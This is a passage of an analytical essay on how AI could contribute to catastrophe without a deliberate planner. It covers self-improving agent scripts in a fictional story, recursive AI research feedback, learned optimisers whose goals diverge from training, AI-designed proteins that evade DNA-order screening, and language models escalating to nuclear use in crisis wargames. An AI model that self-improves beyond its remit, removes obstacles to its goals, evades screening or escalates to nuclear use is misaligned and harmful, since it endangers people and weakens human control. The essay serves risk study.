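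The self-improvement is the least certain step. As printed in the post, the script wouldn't work, because it misspells the variable that holds each idea. It also calls the model with a command that the model made up. Veedrac acknowledges that the code might crash, but adds that only one branch has to succeed. Suppose success takes 20 changes in a row and each works 90% of the time. A single branch then has a 12% chance of succeeding, but at least one of 100 independent branches almost certainly will. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and 100 branches don't help if they all fail at the same point.

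The last step goes from a well-organised search for paperclips to human extinction. The post supports it with little more than the general claim that agents are the most accessible way to do harm on that scale.

### Objections to the tiger

Several commenters on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* challenged the general claim. One argued that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. For example, a request for the length of a piece of wood to the nearest atom just produces a number. Veedrac replied that the danger depends on how much freedom the search has. A search for a number has almost none, but a search for the fastest possible baseball would end in disaster if nothing limited it. Another commenter suggested that this is because people can live only within a narrow range of conditions, such as oxygen levels and the virulence of diseases, and pushing one quantity to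 an extreme tends to push others out of that range.

This is a good argument about unlimited optimisation, but it doesn't show how much optimisation is dangerous. Real searches run out of money, computing power or useful ideas, and a baseball manufacturer stops improving the ball long before it could endanger the stadium.

A different objection was that the post separates thinking from acting too neatly. A system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan, because things go wrong, so the ability to optimise and the tendency to act are not independent. This commenter also found the post more of a story than an argument. Veedrac answered that the model in the story does produce its actions one step at a time, and that being able to think of a good next action is still different from taking it. (The commenter then admitted to not having read the post very carefully, but stood by the concern.)

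Another commenter doubted that the model lacked plans, because it can write down a thought, read it back and continue, and because the characters whose words it predicts want things. Veedrac thought that training on ordinary text would discourage a model from using its own output to plan in this way. That reply is weaker now, because developers train models to reason at length before they answer.

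If every step holds, the post shows how a planner could appear without the model or its owner meaning to create one. It isn't an example of a catastrophe without a planner, because by the end the programs monitor their own progress and remove obstacles, so they would probably pass the causal test for an agent.

### Feedback in automated AI research

Veedrac's programs improve themselves within minutes. The nearest real process is much slower: AI companies use their models to help develop better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra researchers or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". It happens if

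(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both seem to have tripled each year. For the last factor they use 6.5, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. On that estimate, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

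Almost no direct evidence exists for the middle factor, so they work out how large it would need to be, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point of capability would have to make research about 15% more productive.

They then roughly check this against recent progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly speed up engineers. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the feedback has a little under 60% of the strength needed to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

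This is less reassuring than it looks, because the result is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return would be ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to around 7%, which is below their 9%. But the feedback may be weaker than the calculation suggests. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and research effort may have grown faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months.

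The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even feedback above the threshold could fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times cheaper reduces the total cost from 100 to 50.5, so efficiency slightly less than doubles. Further progress would then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which makes spurts likely.

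Some evidence suggests that AI agents take the easy gains first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest had produced 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from a version that already included most of those improvements and made only small further gains.

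Faster AI research would make AI systems more capable, but it would not hurt anyone unless something also connected those systems to things people need. It would also leave less time to put safeguards in place, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. Each round involves designing, training and testing a new model, so the process would probably take months, and people could interrupt it by withholding computing power. The formula does not include a goal, but the systems doing the research are increasingly agents, so a disaster that grew out of this feedback would probably involve agents.

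### Programs that copy themselves without being told to

In all the cases so far, somebody chose a score or asked a question. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation with neither. It started with a "soup" of 131,072 short programs made of random characters. In each round, the simulation paired programs, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the two again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other.

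In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. A typical one was a short loop that wrote itself over its partner, one character at a time. The takeover could be sudden, because a program that doubled its numbers every round would need only 17 rounds to fill the soup. Nobody had made copying the objective, but copying made these programs more common as reliably as if someone had scored them on it.

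The researchers concluded that the first self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified one another, rather than through luck. Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that could spot the first self-copying program before it spread. The soup produced one after about 5 million programs on average. Generating programs at random took 29 million, but this fell to 450,000 when half the characters were working commands. Luck can therefore produce the first self-copying program, and interaction between programs lets it take over.

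Self-copying programs don't arise on their own in every programming language. In SUBLEQ, the shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 characters long, and a variant of the language allowed one of 25. None appeared in billions of attempts, although hand-written ones often took over once the researchers added them. A given sequence of 25 characters comes up at random about once in 10⁶⁰ tries.

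Self-copying programs are very unlikely to arise spontaneously and spread on real computers, because operating systems normally stop programs from overwriting each other and a worm has to exploit a specific flaw. A self-copying program without a goal is dangerous mainly when somebody writes the first copy, as with the Slammer worm, or if a more capable system produces one while doing something else.

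### Does optimisation create agents?

These agentless cases may all be temporary if strong optimisation tends to produce goal-directed agents. The main argument for expecting this is learned optimisation, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues made well known in 2019. Training searches for a system that scores well on many tasks. A system could do this by storing a response for every situation, but 40 yes-or-no facts are enough to describe more than a trillion situations. A system that predicts the results of its options and picks the best could be far smaller and could also handle new situations. Training may therefore favour systems that search through options themselves.

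Such a system's goals can differ from what its training rewarded. Veedrac gives the example of evolution, which selected mammals for passing on their genes but gave them an urge to look after their young and no knowledge of genes. Humans then developed plans that evolution never selected for. *Agents are dangerous* adds that an agent with a general ability to search is limited only by what it understands about the world, and can act to make itself a better optimiser.

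But optimisation can also produce finished answers that can be used without further search. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in tables. A program that looks up its moves in these tables plays those positions better than any grandmaster, without considering the consequences of any move. This works because the positions are few enough to list, so it is a weaker counterexample for tasks as open-ended as running a company.

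Evolution also provides evidence on both sides. It produced people, who plan, but after billions of years most living things still don't. Evolution in Tierra, an early simulation, started from a hand-written self-copying program. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), that program's descendants included parasites, which exploited other programs without planning to.

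A learned optimiser may also be unreliable, as Hägele and colleagues found with their small models. Systems can become agents gradually. *ricraz's Shortform* describes a spectrum from simple rules of thumb to agents, in which the rules may combine into something that pursues a goal.

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a limited task. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* argues from his model that such AI need not be agentic by default, though there may be pressure to make it so. The Hugging Face attack doesn't show that optimisation produces agents when developers aren't trying to build them, because OpenAI had set out to build agents.

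A better test would be to train similar models equally hard, some on short tasks with narrow answers and others on long, varied tasks, and then change the effects of their actions to see which models adapt. If only the models trained on long, varied tasks adapted, the length and variety of the tasks would matter more than the strength of the optimisation. This seems the most likely result, since optimisation can only select for planning where planning improves the score. The agentless stage would then last as long as people kept using their most powerful optimisers for narrow tasks, and companies have strong commercial reasons to use them for broader ones.

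## Dangerous outputs from tool-like systems

Any harm from a tool-like system depends on what people or machines do with its answers. Someone makes a request, the tool returns a hazardous result, a person or machine acts on it, and the action has a physical effect. A fake photograph can do damage as soon as somebody posts it, but somebody has to make a poison from its design before it can hurt anyone.

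The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that AI helps biologists most with ideas and designs, and does not necessarily make it easier to make what they design. The slow part is getting something to work in a laboratory, not obtaining the DNA. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that in many countries a supplier can deliver short pieces of DNA within a day and gene-length pieces in about a week.

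How long a project takes depends mostly on its slowest step. Suppose an ordinary industrial product takes 12 weeks to design, 40 weeks to make and test, and 8 weeks to distribute. If a tool does the design in six hours, more than 300 times faster, the total time falls by only a fifth, from 60 weeks to about 48.

A tool could save more time by producing better designs than by producing designs faster. Suppose one design in four works on average, so the 40 weeks consist of four ten-week rounds of testing. A tool whose designs worked half the time would cut the average to two rounds and save 20 weeks, even if it were no faster than a human designer. The tool would matter even more if nobody could have produced a working design without it. An assessor should therefore ask how often a tool's outputs work, which is harder to find out than how quickly it produces them.

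### Forty thousand molecules overnight

The best-known example of a dangerous output came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company. Conference organisers asked Fabio Urbina and his colleagues there to discuss how their technology could be misused, which the team had never considered. Their software normally looked for useful drugs and avoided toxic molecules, so they set it to look for toxic ones.

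The drug discovery system produced about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team needed only open data, a little programming and a 2015 Mac. The list included known chemical weapons that were not in the training data, which suggests that at least some of the predictions were sound. As with the reversed reward described earlier, software that can avoid toxic molecules can also be used to find them.

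But all 40,000 molecules were predictions. The team did not make any of them or check whether chemists could. The National Academies point out that a designed molecule is useful only if chemists can make it and it reaches and affects the right targets in the body.

A long list of candidates can also contain mostly false alarms. Suppose one molecule in a thousand is as toxic as the search requires, and a model selects 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the molecules it selects would be that toxic, and someone would still have to find out which ones. These numbers are invented, and a search that concentrates on promising molecules should do better.

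Von Csefalvay (2022), replying to Urbina's paper in *A different shade of grey*, complains that the fear is unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough" chemical warfare agents. This is a good objection if the main obstacle is making and using a weapon, since a new design removes neither difficulty. It is weaker if new molecules would be missing from the lists that regulators watch. Urbina's experiment shows that a tool without a goal can produce hazardous designs very quickly, but not how much closer those designs would bring anyone to a weapon.

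### Checking orders for DNA

A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until it is made, and many scientists get the DNA they need from commercial suppliers. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, software checks each order for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens before the supplier ships it. The supplier is therefore a useful place to stop a dangerous order, whatever the customer's motives. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worry about "intentional or accidental" production of hazardous proteins.

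In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI design tools could rewrite a dangerous protein so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognised it. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of rewritten versions on a computer and worked with two large DNA suppliers to test the existing software, which did not reliably detect them.

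The researchers kept the problem confidential while the software's makers developed a fix, and *Science* published the study in October 2025. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the updated software flagged 97% of the rewritten proteins. The *Science* study tested the screening, not the proteins, so it did not establish that the undetected versions would have worked.

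Later evidence is mostly reassuring about current tools. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four updated screening programs on a harder version of the problem. Two did well without changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than their predecessors. The paper also cites a laboratory experiment with harmless proteins, whose results suggest that current design tools may not be able to disguise a protein enough to get past updated screening while keeping it functional.

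The software still screens for proteins that resemble known dangerous ones. If design tools can eventually produce working proteins that barely resemble known ones, Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to fail. Programs that predict what a protein does would be a better defence, but none is ready for routine use.

Like the barriers at the chemical plant, the screening may protect much less well against a planned attack than the 97% figure suggests, because the attacker would look for designs it misses.

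A screening program also protects only against orders that go through it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a US policy of 5 November 2026 that requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* notes that Congress would have to act to cover everyone else. The policy places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools.

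### A trial with novices

General-purpose chatbots might also help by teaching people laboratory skills they lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time, with safety filters turned off. They worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that together modelled a complex biological procedure.

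Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had expected about 40% of those with models to succeed and 19% of those without. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and its members who succeeded at one of the basic tasks tended to do so sooner. After combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.6.

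On the one task where the researchers could compare use with performance, people who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands. The models also often gave wrong answers, which a novice may not know enough to notice.

The trial is the best public evidence on this question, but it took place in the summer of 2025, and current models are much more capable. It may also understate what people could do with more practice using the models. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain. The result is therefore some evidence that physical work was a serious obstacle in 2025, but not a reliable estimate of how much today's models help.

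In all these misuse cases a person supplies the plan, so a resulting catastrophe would still involve an agent. It also might not be fast from the start, because months of production would give other people time to notice. An infectious pathogen could spread quickly after its release because it copies itself, while a poison affects only the people it reaches. The National Academies judged in 2025 that AI-designed toxins would probably cause only local harm. They also judged that no tool then available could design a virus from scratch, but that may no longer be true of current tools.

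### When a trusted tool is wrong

A tool can also contribute to a disaster that nobody intended if many people act on the same wrong answer. Suppose 10,000 clinics each calculate a drug dose, and each has a 0.1% chance of making a dangerous mistake on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten clinics are wrong on an average day, and there are almost never more than 25. If they all rely on one tool that is wrong on 0.1% of days, the average is still ten, but all 10,000 clinics are wrong together about once in three years and none are wrong on other days.

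If the mistake killed people, it would be a strictly agentless disaster. Like the simulated crash with a fake headline, it would need no amplifying loop.

Whether people could stop a dosing error in time depends mainly on when the harm becomes visible. If the wrong dose made patients ill within an hour, doctors would notice that morning. If the symptoms took a month to appear, the clinics could give the wrong dose every day until then. Releasing a new version to 1% of clinics first, and waiting longer than the symptoms take to appear, would limit such an error to 100 clinics.

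As with the fake headline, a second opinion helps only if it is independent, and two chatbots may make the same mistake. People are also more likely to catch a wrong answer if it looks strange. In the laboratory trial, participants with language models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. A mistake in that trial resulted in a failed experiment.

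It is much harder to see how an accidental error would cause a catastrophe. Only a small part of the population takes any one drug, and a faulty factory design usually causes trouble in the first few factories, before anyone has built thousands. The more worrying uses are those where an answer affects an essential service almost at once, such as settings for electricity grids or water treatment. Even then, a catastrophe would require widespread and irreversible damage before people could switch to manual control.

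### Is it safer to build tools?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that building tools instead of agents would be safer because a tool depends on somebody else to act. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A much more capable AI could similarly work out which action would best achieve some aim, explain its reasoning and the action's likely results, and leave the decision to the user. His proposal assumes that the user can understand the output well enough to reject a bad plan.

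Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that this is the difficult part. A plan from a very capable system could have too many consequences to list, so the system would have to choose which to mention. To choose well, it would need to know what people care about, which is much of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. On this view, having a person carry out the plan offers little protection if the person can't check it.

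Their disagreement is largely about how hard it is to check an answer. A computer can verify many mathematical proofs that nobody could have found unaided, so a person can use them without trusting the system that wrote them. No comparable check exists for a plan to reform a country's economy. Karnofsky's proposal therefore seems sound for some tasks and weak for others, even if the same tool performs all of them.

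*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) argues that people would face pressure to turn tools into agents even if tools were safer. One reason is commercial, since human review is slow. If a system produces a decision in ten seconds and a person takes five minutes to review it, removing the review makes the process about 30 times faster. The other reason is that a system that can choose what to read, what to test and how long to think will often learn more than one that waits for instructions. Branwen assumes that people who now act on a tool's output will eventually let software act on it instead.

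The spread of coding and trading agents since then supports the commercial half of his argument. But the commercial pressure to skip review varies. A five-minute review adds little delay to a bridge that takes three years to build, and customers or regulators may insist on review where mistakes are expensive.

Drexler partly accepts that people want automation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes building AI as many separate services. He argued that these services could do a very wide range of work, including AI research itself. People would still choose the larger aims, and could compare the results of competing services before acting on them. This assumes that people, or services they can oversee, connect one task to the next.

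Dividing work among AI services with narrow tasks would make it harder for any one service to carry out a long plan of its own. It would offer less protection against accidents that involve no agent, because the services can still interfere with one another, as Amazon's DNS programs did. Somebody could also connect several harmless services into a system that pursues a goal, much like the paperclip programs in Veedrac's story.

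### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues revived the case for non-agentic AI in 2025 with their Scientist AI proposal. One of the system's two main parts produces theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

It should also keep several theories in mind when the data don't settle which one is right. In simplified form, the probability that an action causes harm is

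P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)

where Σ adds up the results for all the theories. Suppose that one theory is 95% likely to be correct and gives a 0.1% chance of harm, while another is 5% likely and gives a 60% chance. The total is about 3.1%. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would report 0.1%, and might approve an action that the full calculation would reject.

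Bengio and his colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if the estimate were too high. This automatic check could work much faster than a human reviewer, but it can only be as good as the estimate, and somebody has to define harm broadly enough to include the things that matter.

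The Scientist AI proposal doesn't remove the need to control who can ask the system questions. A system with extensive knowledge of diseases could help someone cause one, even if it is perfectly honest and has no goals. It might also give the same wrong probability to every agent that relies on it. The proposal mainly addresses the danger that the AI itself becomes a planner, so the other ways its outputs could lead to harm need separate safeguards.

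### When does a tool become part of an agent?

Connecting a tool directly to a machine does not by itself create an agent, because the connection doesn't give the tool a goal. But it can remove the person who might have caught an error. For example, a program might calculate a farm's watering schedule each morning and send it to the pumps. If the schedule is wrong, the pumps may flood the field before the farmer wakes up, and neither the program nor the pumps will detect the mistake.

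The farmer could then install a sensor that switches off the pumps whenever the soil is wet. The system now responds to soil moisture, but only by a fixed rule, so, like a thermostat, it still fails the causal test for an agent.

Suppose instead that a system uses the program to predict the harvest from several possible schedules, tries the best one, measures the results and changes its approach when the crops do badly. That system is a goal-directed agent by the definition used here, even if the program itself is still only a tool. The system would also be a planner if its schedule relied on draining a neighbour's well.

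An automated laboratory can also go from being a tool to being goal-directed. The Congressional Research Service describes laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation. If such a laboratory only carries out a list of experiments that a scientist has approved, it is just executing a tool's output quickly. If it also tests the products and uses the results to choose the next design, the whole system may pursue a goal even though each part has a narrow job. An assessor can check this by changing which test results count as success and seeing whether the laboratory starts making something else.

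Such a laboratory could also speed up the physical work that now limits many dangerous designs. The National Academies expect that better automation may reduce delays in building and testing. Fewer people would also see the results along the way. An outside supplier that screens DNA orders would still provide a chance to stop the process, even if nobody inside the laboratory noticed a problem. A laboratory that makes its own DNA would not need to place an order, so it matters that the new US policy also covers purchases of DNA synthesis equipment.

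## Automated military escalation

Nuclear weapons can already kill on a large scale, whereas most of the processes described so far would need some new connection to anything that could. People have built thousands of warheads, and command systems are ready to launch many of them. To cause widespread and permanent harm, an AI system would only have to trigger a launch, which a small error could do.

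### Critch's two flash wars

Andrew Critch tells two versions of a "flash war" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In both, two rival countries develop AI to monitor foreign arsenals, and each hopes to deter the other from attacking. In the first version, mentioned earlier, each country's system automatically retaliates with everything it has, and one malfunction starts a war that kills everyone.

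In the second version, each country appoints a team to watch the system's output and publicly instructs the team to retaliate just as completely. One day a malfunction misinforms a team, and war follows as before. Adding people doesn't change the outcome because they do what the wiring did in the first version. Publishing the instructions makes the threat more believable, but also makes it harder for the teams to hesitate.

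Critch calls the practice of deterring major threats with major threats an "essential causal component" of both wars, alongside the malfunction. A simple formula shows why:

yearly chance of war ≈ f × r

Here f is the number of convincing false alarms a year, and r is the chance that one of them leads to a launch. As an illustration, if there is one such alarm every ten years and a 1% chance that people respond by launching, the risk is 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. If retaliation is automatic, r rises to 100% and the yearly risk to 10%, so a war within 50 years is almost certain. To bring the risk back down to 0.1% a year, false alarms would have to become 100 times rarer. If the two countries did not threaten each other, r would be close to zero, and the same malfunction would produce a wrong reading but almost certainly no launch.

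The formula leaves out deliberate attacks that the threat prevents, so it doesn't show that giving up deterrence would be safer overall. Critch also stipulates that everyone dies, though a large nuclear war would be a catastrophe even if most people survived it.

### Why a war is harder to stop than a crash

Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that interacting weapons could start a "flash war" much as interacting trading programs cause flash crashes. He added that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading in a crash.

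Suppose two navies patrol a strait with armed robot boats, and one boat mistakes a sharp turn for an attack and fires. If one side's boats answer each attack with 1.5 times the force and the other side's answer with 0.8 times, each full exchange multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2. This multiplier is the loop gain. After ten exchanges the fighting is about six times as intense, which takes less than two minutes if each exchange lasts ten seconds. If the second side answers with only 0.6 times the force, the gain is 0.9 and the fighting dies down, so one side's restraint can be enough even when the other side overreacts every time. But navies keep their rules of engagement secret, so neither side could work out the gain in advance or test how the two fleets would interact.

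The most important difference from a market is that no authority can stop both sides in a war or undo the losses. In the Flash Crash, the exchange paused trading for everyone at once, and other exchanges later cancelled the worst trades. A navy can pause only its own boats, and it may lose them if it pauses first. Governments can set up hotlines and agree on limits beforehand, but each then has to trust the other to comply.

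The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the same parallel and urges military leaders to learn from financial regulators. Some of the regulators' methods would work without an authority over both sides. For example, a navy could limit how many targets its boats may attack before they need new orders, which would reduce the loop gain whatever the other side did.

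Competition could make such limits unpopular. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre argued that militaries don't necessarily want to take people out of the loop, but may feel forced to if an opponent's machines decide faster. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue more broadly in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that advanced AI would speed up human affairs and remove the margin of error that has allowed conflicting values to coexist. Both arguments are plausible reasons to expect pressure, but neither shows how strong it would be.

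A battle between robot boats would also be far from a catastrophe. It would probably have to lead to the use of nuclear weapons to become one, and national leaders might have hours or days to prevent that. The kind of flash war that seems most likely to start would therefore also leave people the most time before irreversible harm.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected by clouds for the flames of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because he did not fully trust the new system.

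Defense One (2015) credits Petrov's common sense and states that he decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov later said that he telephoned them to report a malfunction.

Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had confirmed the alarm, it would have gone to the military command and then to the political leadership. Ground radar provided another check, since it should have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did. Petrov stopped the error early, when this was easy to do. But nobody knows what the leaders would have done if he had told them the attack was real, so the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes further than the evidence.

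His doubt was also statistically sound. Suppose that in any given week the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rate also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 91%. This benefit disappears if both reports pass through one AI system that makes the same mistake about each.

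Defense One contrasts Petrov with the trading programs of 2010 and describes a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker". That is fair, but a simple program could have done part of his job. A program that waited for radar, instead of passing on every satellite detection, would not have raised the alarm. Petrov's particular contribution was noticing that five missiles made no sense as an attack, which nobody had programmed Oko to consider.

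### Language models in crisis games

Warning systems like Oko only report apparent attacks, whereas a language model can also recommend what to do. Several experiments have tested what language models would recommend in a nuclear crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, was an influential early study. Five language models, all now long out of date, played the leaders of invented countries and chose their actions from a fixed list. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback.

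Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, for up to 40 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland.

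| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic threat | Games in which it reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both through accidents) |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model in any game chose one of the eight options that involved a concession.

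The rules gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more violent than the model intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that the escalation was an accident. At 10% per action, a side that takes ten such actions has a 65% chance of at least one accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 faced defeat and chose nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into all-out war.

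A critic on LessWrong objected, in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, that Payne's totals count these 46 accidents as the models' own behaviour. This is a fair complaint about the totals. The accidents also only escalated the conflict, whereas a real fault might just as easily stop a missile from launching. Still, the two wars illustrate Critch's point well on a small scale. The accident could cause all-out war only because GPT-5.2 had deliberately escalated to within three steps of it.

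### Why the models escalated

The rules of Payne's game may explain much of the escalation. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a side that gained enough won. Conceding therefore tended to lose territory. Every game also ended with a winner, no matter how many people would have died. A player that cared only about winning had little reason to back down, especially just before a deadline.

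*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. The researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI models could make any move and set their own aims. They avoided war, even when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

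If this result holds up, it suggests that the escalation came from pursuing a goal that people had supplied. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also can't tell whether their results differ from Payne's because of the objectives or because their players weren't choosing from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate the two explanations.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation. Language models learn about nuclear strategy from published writing, most of which is about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model would therefore learn mainly from the public statements.

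The two writers also object to using such games as evidence of how people would behave in a crisis. Wargames exist to study human judgement, they argue, so a game between language models provides information only about language models. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) supports part of this objection. In a wargame about the Arctic, a model playing Russia put effective pressure on the human players, but such models tend to portray states as more rational than they are and can miss their leaders' psychology.

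This objection has less force when the question is what a model would advise. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly by giving eight models 151 expert-written situations, 76 of them about escalation. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers on escalation. The share of those answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

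These rates look far lower than Payne's, but his are per game and these are per decision. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game with two players and 20 turns would be about 55%. Real decisions are not independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely, but a small rate per decision can still add up to a serious risk over a long crisis.

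The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic strike increased the rate of nuclear choices for three models, by up to 8 percentage points.

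The format was artificial, because a real adviser could suggest private talks or ask for more information. The experiment also did not compare the models with people. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China game, without nuclear options, in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. These experiments show that a model's advice can depend on details that should not matter, including which run a leader happens to see, but none of them shows that a model would cause a war.

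### Who controls a launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. These are statements of intent, and no country can inspect another's command system to check that it complies.

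These promises would rule out Critch's first story but not necessarily his second, in which people make the decision using false information. A promise about the final decision does not prevent an AI system from filtering the sensor data, estimating the chance that an attack is real or drafting the options. The American wording is broader because it covers "informing" the president, but someone must still decide which warnings and advice are critical. The promises also don't cover conventional autonomous weapons, which could start the fighting that leads to a nuclear crisis.

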